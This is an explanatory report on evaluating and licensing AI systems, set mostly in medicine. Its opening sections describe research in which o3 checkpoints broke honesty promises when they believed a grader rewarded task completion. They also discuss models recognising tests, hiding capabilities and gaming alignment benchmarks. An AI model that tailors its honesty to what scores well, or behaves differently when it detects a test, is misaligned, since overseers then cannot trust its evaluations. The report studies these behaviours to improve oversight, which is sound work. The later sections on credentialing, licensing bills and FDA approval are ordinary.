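Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test. In one example they describe, GPT-5.5 recognised such a statement as a test and wrote code in the style that users supposedly preferred.

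They therefore changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of fictional documents they had generated, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described what different people or programs prefer. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI system behaves, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

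The researchers needed to set the grader's preference against another authority's. In early trials they changed only one authority's preference, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that copied the grader's taste might therefore have been trying to serve its users. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

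| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader raised the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise nearly seventyfold, compared with about twofold for the early checkpoint. By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended largely on its beliefs about what would score well. The trend also appeared, less uniformly, in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code.

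These checkpoints were not publicly available, and o3 is an old model. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. Safety training might remove the habit, but they doubt that it reliably would, because a model skilled at pleasing graders would score well in that training too. There are signs of the same habit in newer systems. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned.

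### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same difficulty arises when a developer uses tests to argue that its systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. Part of the argument is that its models probably lack strong abilities they have kept hidden, and that Anthropic's assessment of their conduct would probably have revealed any severe and pervasive misalignment. The report acknowledges that hidden abilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

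In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) evaluated that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

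The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review's central criticism concerns sensitivity. A reassuring result is worth very little if the method would have given it whether or not the models were misaligned, just as a clear scan means little from a system that misses most cancers.

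The reviewers' reason for reassurance weakens as models improve, because it depends on knowing what a model cannot do. In June, METR's 38 hard tasks were not enough to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment on earlier trends and information from Anthropic as well as its own tests.

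Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether the models simply learned to game the tests during training.

### What an assessor can infer from behaviour

Success is more informative than failure. A system that correctly diagnoses new cases whose answers it could not have obtained has the skill to do so, even if it recognised the test, though it might not use that skill when nobody is checking. Failure may reflect a lack of skill, a badly worded prompt or deliberate underperformance. A developer can investigate the cause by briefly training the system on correct answers to similar questions. If its performance improves greatly after a handful of examples, the system probably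 had most of the skill already.

Good conduct in a test is the weakest evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is a grader-pleaser, and that 95 percent of both grader-pleasers and sincere models would pass an honesty test. A pass leaves the probability at 10 percent. Suppose also that an experiment like the one on o3 would produce a large shift in behaviour in 80 percent of grader-pleasers and 5 percent of sincere models. If the model shows no such shift, the probability falls to about 2 percent. Both tests observe only behaviour, but the second compares how the model behaves under different beliefs.

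Most overseers cannot retrain a model, but they can change the setting in which it answers questions. Suppose a language model makes unsupported claims in 1 percent of its test answers and 4 percent of its answers to nurses. The nurses may be asking harder questions, or the model may be more careful in tests. To find out which, overseers can give the model the nurses' questions again, both as originally written and in the format of a test. If the error rate is 4 percent both times, the nurses' questions are probably harder. If it falls to 1 percent in the test format, the model is responding to the format, and its test scores overstate how careful it will be with nurses.

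## How human experts are credentialed, and proposals to license AI the same way

Hospitals already rely on doctors' judgments that they cannot fully check. The managers of the hospital with the lung-scan system don't know whether their radiologist read last night's scans correctly, and most could not tell by looking at them. They trust her because others have examined her, watched her work for years and can still stop her from practising. Several US researchers and policy groups now propose similar checks for AI systems.

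### From medical school to malpractice

The radiologist began at an accredited medical school, meaning an outside body had inspected its teaching. She then took the three Steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 tests the science behind medicine, Step 2 tests clinical knowledge, and Step 3 tests patient management.

Next came residency, several years of treating patients under supervision. Many residency programmes decide how closely to supervise a trainee one task at a time. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed this in 2005 and called it entrustment. It usually has five levels:

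| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch |
| 2 | Perform the task with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Perform it with a supervisor close by |
| 4 | Perform it alone |
| 5 | Supervise others |

A resident might be at level 4 for reading chest X-rays and level 2 for taking a lung biopsy. Tara Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2008 that when supervisors decide how much independence to give a trainee, they look for truthfulness, conscientiousness and an awareness of one's own limits as well as skill. A trainee may therefore lose more independence by hiding a small mistake than by admitting a large one.

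The state medical board then gave the radiologist a licence. US medical licences are not limited to a specialty, so hers would legally allow her to deliver babies. In practice, the hospital limits her work by granting privileges, which are permissions to perform named procedures there. She may have a privilege for lung biopsies but not for heart surgery. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, expects a hospital to review a doctor's early work closely whenever it grants a new privilege, and to keep monitoring the doctor's results afterwards.

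A radiologist's specialty board certifies her separately and keeps testing her. The American Board of Radiology used to give radiologists an exam every ten years and now sends them short questions throughout the year. If she practises badly, the state medical board can fine her, order retraining, or suspend or revoke her licence, and the hospital can withdraw a privilege. The National Practitioner Data Bank records serious actions so that she can't hide them by moving to another state. A patient she harms can also sue her.

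Later layers of credentialing exist because the earlier ones miss things. An exam won't reveal that a doctor ignores nurses' warnings, but a supervisor may notice within a week. A supervisor, in turn, can't tell whether a 30-year-old resident will still read scans well at 70.

### How well licensing exams predict practice

The best-known evidence comes from a Canadian study by Robyn Tamblyn of McGill University and colleagues. They followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996, in which candidates question and examine actors playing patients. They counted the complaints that medical regulators retained after investigation over the doctors' first 2 to 12 years of practice. According to Patient Care Online's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*, a communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 1.17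 more complaints per 100 doctors a year, a 38 percent increase. That implies a rise from about 3 complaints to just over 4. The scores therefore help predict complaint rates for groups of doctors but are of very little use for predicting whether one doctor will receive a complaint, since at least 95 in 100 of the poor communicators would have none retained in a given year.

The Medical Council of Canada (2009) reported that the doctors' scores spanned about seven standard deviations on the clinical skills exam and four on the first part of the qualifying exam. Both ranges are wider than two standard deviations, which is already a large gap.

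Multiple-choice scores predicted less, tracking complaints overall but not complaints about communication or quality of care, according to Wellbery in *Tips from Other Journals*. This matters for AI because most exam results developers report are multiple-choice scores. Canada and the United States dropped their live clinical skills exams in 2021, so a system could now pass every Step of the USMLE without questioning a patient.

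*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), by John Norcini and colleagues, compared the Step 2 scores of doctors trained abroad with death rates among their hospital patients. Each additional standard deviation on the exam was associated with about a 4 percent lower risk of death, for example 48 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 50. A later analysis, which the USMLE (2023) publicised in support of its own exam, covered nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania and more than 1,750 doctors. It again found lower mortality among the patients of higher scorers, along with shorter stays.

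*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* similarly linked low marks in the British exams for general practitioners and hospital physicians to later sanctions. It also notes that Norcini and colleagues implied causation without discussing it directly. High scorers may get jobs at better hospitals, for example, and researchers can adjust for that only as far as their data allow.

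*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributed 5 percent of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying to differences between doctors and 12 percent to differences between hospitals. An exam of individual doctors therefore couldn't explain much more than 5 percent of that variability, unless high scorers cluster in the same hospitals. The larger share for hospitals is another reason for local validation.

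These effects are too small to detect by watching one doctor. An assessor would need about 183,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a death rate of 50 per 1,000 from one of 48. No doctor treats that many in a career, so boards have to rely on exams instead. A widely used AI system might treat that many in a few months, so once it is in use, a regulator could measure its results directly without needing an exam to predict them.

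### Assumptions that fit people better than software

The evidence that licensing exams work comes entirely from studies of people, and most of it is correlational. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, found that people who do well in medical school exams also do well in licensing exams. It called for comparisons with other assessments to establish whether licensing exams provide any evidence of their own. Exam scores may predict good care because able, diligent people score well and also wash their hands, return calls and notice when a patient looks worse, whereas an AI system can score well without any of those habits.

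Tamblyn's study compared the exam scores of 3,424 doctors with the complaints later made against them. A regulator could in principle do the same for AI systems, but it would have perhaps a dozen widely used models, several from the same company, which is too few to learn much about the exam.

Credentialing also assumes that practitioners change little after they pass the exam. Doctors mostly change slowly, so retesting them every few years is a reasonable way to catch outdated knowledge, but a developer can replace an AI system overnight. If a faulty update arrives at a random time, the next test will come six months later on average if tests are annual, and a year later if they are held every two years. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends reassessing a clinical AI system at fixed intervals and after any material change to the system, its patients or its setting.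 It also recommends letting someone outside the team that deployed the system trigger a review. This is a better rule than periodic testing alone, though regulators would have to define a material change. If every bug fix counts, hospitals may delay updates that would make patients safer.

Copies of an AI system also share the same blind spots. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 2,000 patients a year, and each doctor has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous blind spot, such as misreading scarred lungs. About ten doctors will have it, and they will see about 20,000 patients. If one AI system with the same 1 percent chance sees all two million patients, the expected number exposed is still 20,000, but the actual number will be either zero or two million. A patient whose doctor has the blind spot can usually escape it by asking another doctor, but asking another copy of the system wouldn't help. Colleagues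 also notice a bad doctor partly because her results differ from theirs, but comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal a flaw they all share.

Copying an AI system also has advantages, since the developer can repair every copy at once, whereas a medical board has to retrain doctors one by one. But a board that accepts a small risk of incompetence in each new doctor should not accept the same risk in a system that will treat two million people.

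Finally, licensing works partly because professionals fear losing their income and reputation if they cut corners. Revoking an AI system's licence does not punish the software, so the penalty has to fall on the company behind it. The company might also retrain the model slightly, give it a new name and apply again, which a struck-off doctor cannot do. And if hundreds of clinics depend on the system, a regulator may hesitate to switch it off.

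### Two proposals for a licence

Bressman et al. (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that licensing would suit clinical AI better than the rules for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a generative model can perform many tasks. It may also combine one company's base model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly accountable. Bressman et al. compare today's worries about made-up answers with nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and badly trained doctors, which licensing helped to settle.

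A plan reproduced by Penn LDI gives each layer of a doctor's credentials an AI counterpart. An AI system would take "AI national board examinations" for each competence, then complete a "residency" at health systems experienced with AI. Its licence would specify which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would grant privileges within those limits and could withdraw them. The system would retake updated tests every year, and boards could put it on probation, demand a patch or revoke its licence, recording the action in a public database. The clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm while a clinician supervises the system, but liability would shift to the developer as the system's autonomy grows.

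The second proposal, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three USMLE Steps and any relevant specialty exams. It would then handle up to a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a one- or two-year licence for that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the licensing system, and its certification would bind the states.

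The exam requirement would probably exclude few leading models, which already get more than 90 percent of USMLE-style questions right, although it sounds stricter than the one for doctors because half of recent candidates would fail it. Since 2022, Step 1 candidates have received only a pass or a fail, so the regulator would need to get the underlying scores from the exam's owners.

Most of the useful evidence would therefore come from the supervised period. If reviewers check 1,000 cases and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.3 percent, by the rule of three. At a clinic with 5,000 visits a year, that upper bound equals 15 harmed patients. If the licence covered 400 such clinics, the bound would rise to 6,000 patients a year. Bergman's restriction to one setting limits this risk, but the protection would weaken if regulators treated success at one clinic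 as sufficient for the next.

The two proposals differ over what to license. *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) reports that the first would give the developer a licence for the base model. Bergman objects to a federal plan to review powerful models before release because such reviews assess the model, while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Bergman has the stronger case, since the same model can behave quite differently with other instructions, other records to search or other patients. Bressman and colleagues partly address the objection by letting hospitals grant local privileges, but small clinics may have no committee able to make that decision.

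### State bills and their critics

In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The most detailed licensing proposal is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill this year, and neither passed. A member of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that circulates model state laws, submitted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for debate, but it is not ALEC policy.

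The bill would license a company, rather than a program, to provide care through AI. The table sets it beside the two academic proposals.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Exams for each competence | Human median or better on the USMLE | Conditions including insurance, safety and reporting |
| Trial period | Supervised pilot at accredited centres | Set number of reviewed cases | Normally two years, with limits the state may choose |
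| Afterwards | Yearly retests | Renewal every one or two years | Full licence if results match human benchmarks |
| Who decides | Federal and state bodies | New federal office | State licensing director |

Some of the bill's safeguards are sensible. During the trial period, the state could cap the number of patients, limit the diseases treated and require doctors to review a set number of cases. The company would have to keep a record of every version of its system for two years so investigators could replay its decision for a particular patient.

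The exceptions weaken much of this protection. The company need not record parts it cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, although an unannounced change to that model could alter every decision. Consenting patients who live in an area short of doctors or have a severe illness are among those a trial most needs to protect, but the caps on patient numbers don't apply to them if a doctor attests to their situation. If the state misses its deadline, normally 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the conditions. In version 2.0, this licence lasts at most another 90 days.

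Tightening the rules later would be hard. Any general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so four members could block it. The director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients. Without proof of a suspected flaw, a regulator could still investigate or suspend one company, but could not easily impose a precaution on all of them.

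Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) objects that a board can question and discipline a doctor, whereas this licence binds a company while software makes the decision. Version 2.1 of the bill does not make the doctor each company names as medical director automatically liable for the system's outputs, and it caps damages for harms such as pain during the trial period. A cap might draw companies into a supervised scheme, as the bill's supporters hope, but it also weakens the threat of damages meant to keep a licensed provider careful.

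Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to comparing AI agents with clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports his argument that an AI agent is "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He wants independent checks of promotional claims and close attention to the conditions of use. A licensing board could require both, so his argument is strongest against schemes that rely on a company's own claims about its product.

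The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea of an AI physician, answering "Not AI" in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* But in an October framework it accepts "licensure" when the word means authorising an AI system for a defined clinical role. Later that month it proposed dividing liability according to who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Under that proposal, a hospital that gave a doctor only seconds to approve an answer she could not check would bear more of the liability than she would.

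The AMA's version of AI licensing resembles hospital privileges more than a medical licence, and privileges are the part of human credentialing that applies best to AI. They cover named tasks at one hospital, which can withdraw them the same day. They are also based on observed results, so they depend less on how much a candidate resembles a person.

Utah, which already allows an AI system to renew some prescriptions, published a draft bill on November 24 and is still inviting comments on it. The draft sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system only makes suggestions. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful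 review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Under this definition, a company could not call its system supervised just because a doctor approves answers in batches.

People who support licensing AI in principle can still object to how a particular state grants it autonomy. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's earlier approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Bressman has also urged states to set clear standards instead of letting developers choose the terms.

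### How courts qualify experts

When US federal courts assess an expert, they decide only whether a jury may hear that person's opinion in a particular case. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so a mechanic without a degree may testify about brakes. The side calling the witness must then show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

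In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges assessing a scientific method to consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The list is flexible, and in 1999 the Court required judges to assess the methods of experts outside science too. A judge can therefore accept an eminent professor's qualifications but exclude the professor's opinion because the method behind it is unsound.

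Rule 702 requires the judge to look at how a method was applied in the particular case. This is a useful addition to licensing for an overseer, because a licensed system may be reliable in general and still have applied its method badly to a blurred scan.

However, the rule is written for witnesses, and a party may submit a program's output without a witness. An expert who testifies may also be unable to explain the software. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not recall what he had typed or explain how the program worked. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. New York courts follow their own rules of evidence, but a federal court would face the same difficulty.

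Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap in federal courts. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to that evidence if a witness presented it, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. A committee of judges and lawyers voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department opposed. One worry is that the rule might encourage parties to replace experts with software that nobody can cross-examine, although the committee wrote in its note that this is not the rule's purpose.

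The comment period on proposed Rule 707 ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the timetable for federal rules it could not take effect before December 2027, even if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress does not object. Until then, judges can apply Rule 901, which lets a party authenticate a program's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result. This standard is lower than Rule 707's because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process is accurate.

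## How medical devices are approved

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the FDA, which treats diagnostic software as a medical device, to sell the hospital its lung-scan system. The agency judges whether the evidence supports the specific use the company plans to market. It can therefore authorise a system that does one narrow job well but isn't an expert in any wider sense.

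### Intended use and risk

The intended use is the company's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for, and who will use it. The FDA also reads the company's advertising, so the company can't label its software a measuring tool and then market it as a cancer detector.

A device's risk class depends heavily on its stated intended use. Software that measures a nodule's width carries less risk than software that recommends skipping a biopsy, even if both use the same model. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, class II covers moderate-risk devices, and class III covers high-risk devices such as implanted defibrillators. The class and the novelty of the device together determine which of three routes the company takes.

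| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one |
| De Novo | The device is of a new type, with low to moderate risk | General rules plus rules written for this type give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device's own evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

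More than nine in ten AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate.

An authorisation limits what the company may claim, but doctors can still use the device in other ways. If the lung-scan system's intended use covers only adults and a doctor runs it on a 14-year-old, the FDA's review doesn't support accepting the answer. The overseer has to compare the intended use with how staff use the device.

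### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Google's system screened for in Thailand. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains that staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and get a result within minutes. If the system detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should return in a year. The clinic defers fully to the system because nobody there can check the result.

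*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The practices' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training each, and none had photographed eyes before. Partway through, the researchers began seeking patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with retinopathy, and they later corrected the specificity for this change in recruitment.

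For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of images with a different camera that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's results. The system could therefore be marked wrong for missing disease that its own photographs didn't show. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the developer away from it until the data were final.

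Abràmoff and colleagues set the goals in advance, after discussing them with the FDA. The statistical test required the data to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. The targets for the measured values were higher, at 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The system reached a sensitivity of 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and a specificity of 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). It passed, but the trial did not establish that its true sensitivity is above 85 percent, because the confidence interval extends below that value.

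These figures cover the 819 patients who had both a reference grade and a result from the system. Another 33 had a reference grade, but the system rejected their images as too poor, and 10 of those patients had the disease. How much this matters depends on what the clinic does with such patients. The table uses the counts before the correction.

| Patients with unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
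|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| All sent to a specialist | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| All sent home | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |

Another 40 patients had no complete reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, which was still high enough to pass.

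### Why this is better evidence than an exam score

The trial tested the system on the decision a clinic would give it, whether to refer a patient to a specialist, with patients like the clinic's own and beginners taking the photographs. An overseer can therefore use the counts to see what would happen if the clinic relied on the system. Of the 581 patients the system cleared, 25, or about 4 percent, had disease that needed a specialist. Of the 238 it referred, 173 had such disease. It missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

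An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about 10 percentage points to the stricter reference standard, the inexperienced photographers and the less selective choice of patients. A benchmark score alone would not have shown the effects of these differences.

The trial did not include a group of doctors doing the same job. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by a similar standard, but in different patients. They also note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. If specialists examine half of patients and catch 73 percent of the cases among them, they find about 37 percent of all cases. A system that catches 87 percent would find more even if only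 45 percent of patients used it. That is a good reason to defer to the system in clinics where patients often wouldn't otherwise be examined, although the trial didn't measure whether anyone kept their sight as a result. The system's developer paid for the study, and the lead investigator held shares in the company.

The result doesn't extend to other eye diseases. The system did not flag six of the eleven patients who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The device is authorised only for diabetic eye disease, so this is not a fault, but a patient who hears "negative" may think their eyes are healthy.

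### Approving updates in advance

A company that changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than software that its developer could improve every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified future changes along with the original device. In the plan, the company lists the changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

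For the lung-scan system, a plan might let the developer retrain the model for a new scanner and release the new version if it catches at least 270 of 300 cancers in a sealed test set. The developer could not use the plan to extend the system to children's scans, because that would change the intended use.

Such a plan works only if its test reliably rejects inadequate versions. Suppose the developer tries 20 inadequate versions on the same 300 cancers, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version will pass. A careful plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new cases.

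### Monitoring after approval

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and the agency can seek a recall or order further studies. These reports are more likely to reveal that a program crashes than that it misses disease. A clinic that deferred to IDx-DR would have sent home the 25 patients whose disease the program missed, without knowing about the errors.

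Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience "that's not always happening." In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, but the request set no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

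### Criticisms of the system

IDx-DR's trial was unusual. In a 2021 analysis in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which rely on cases collected earlier. None of the 54 devices Wu's team considered high-risk had a prospective study, and only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned results for demographic groups. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found similar gaps in 2024 among 692 devices. Fewer than 4 percent of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and about 82 percent left out their ages.

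These counts cover only what companies made public, and the FDA sees much more than the summaries. A retrospective test can also be good for software that reads stored images, provided the images are representative and nobody has removed the blurred ones. But these points don't help a hospital much, because it has to decide from the summary alone whether the evidence fits its own patients.

Under the 510(k) route, a device needs only to match an already marketed device, called its predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by matching an earlier device, so small shortfalls can add up over successive devices. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached American patients this way without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that the route was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it. In 2023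 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices had a direct predicate that contained no AI.

The weakness of a chain of predicates depends on the rules for that type of device. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a new class II category, retinal diagnostic software (FDA, *DE NOVO CLASSIFICATION REQUEST FOR IDx-DR*). IDx-DR became the predicate for later devices (BioCentury, *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022) lists a competitor, AEYE-DS, as "substantially equivalent". But the category's rules require companies to supply clinical performance data for every new device, which makes the chain much safer than one in which companies compare only technical specifications.

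Recalls suggest that some devices reach the market too early. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, and that about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices with no reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls. The figures don't prove that better trials would have prevented the recalls, because a recall may be only a software correction and a popular device has more users to notice its faults. Hospitals still have reason to watch a new device most closely in its first year.

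*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators look at a system's average performance and don't require well-calibrated confidence for each answer. This criticism would apply even to a device with an excellent trial. An autonomous system needs calibrated confidence more than an advisory one does, because its own confidence may alone determine whether a doctor sees the case.

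### Why language models fit badly

IDx-DR takes four photographs and gives one of three results (disease, no disease, or images too poor to read), while a language model accepts anything a person can type. Suppose a hospital wants to know that its chatbot makes serious errors less than 1 percent of the time for each of 50 conditions in each of 10 groups of patients. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 error-free cases for every combination, or 150,000 in all, and it might have to repeat the testing after an update.

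The FDA acknowledged in an August 2026 discussion paper that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The intended use can also shift during a conversation. A chatbot may start by explaining what a nodule is and later tell the patient to skip the follow-up scan. The underlying model may also change if the seller rents it from another developer.

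Licensing, which Bressman favours, is one solution. A company can also make a language model fit the device rules by limiting it to one task with a fixed form of answer, but this removes much of what made the model attractive.

### The FDA's position in 2026

An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and that none used generative AI. Several generative AI devices have breakthrough designation, which gives a company faster and closer contact with reviewers but doesn't permit it to sell the device. Harrison.ai announced in November that its software for drafting radiology reports had received this designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

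The August paper sorts the functions of generative AI by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence range from offering information, through directing a person's action and acting under supervision, to acting alone. Under the "competency-based" approach the paper considers, a company would first run benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results clinically. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for clinical confirmation, which range from old patient records, through "shadow deployment" (running the system on live cases without affecting care), to a prospective trial. The company would have to test the finished product rather than rely only on results for the underlying model.

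Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that this is ordinary device testing under new names. Lenz also points out that the paper discusses how to measure performance against set criteria, but not how a company should derive those criteria for a product with open-ended outputs.

The more important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose a company could sell a product after 300 error-free cases. The product's rate of grave errors could still be close to 1 percent, and if it saw 100,000 patients in its first month, it might make nearly 1,000 such errors. The exchange is reasonable only if the company starts with few patients or the monitoring can catch errors within days. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

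None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is not even draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

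Some generative AI products are reaching patients without premarket authorisation. A pilot called TEMPO exempts its participants from this requirement while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by telephone through an AI voice. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's oversight, even though many people ask them for medical advice.

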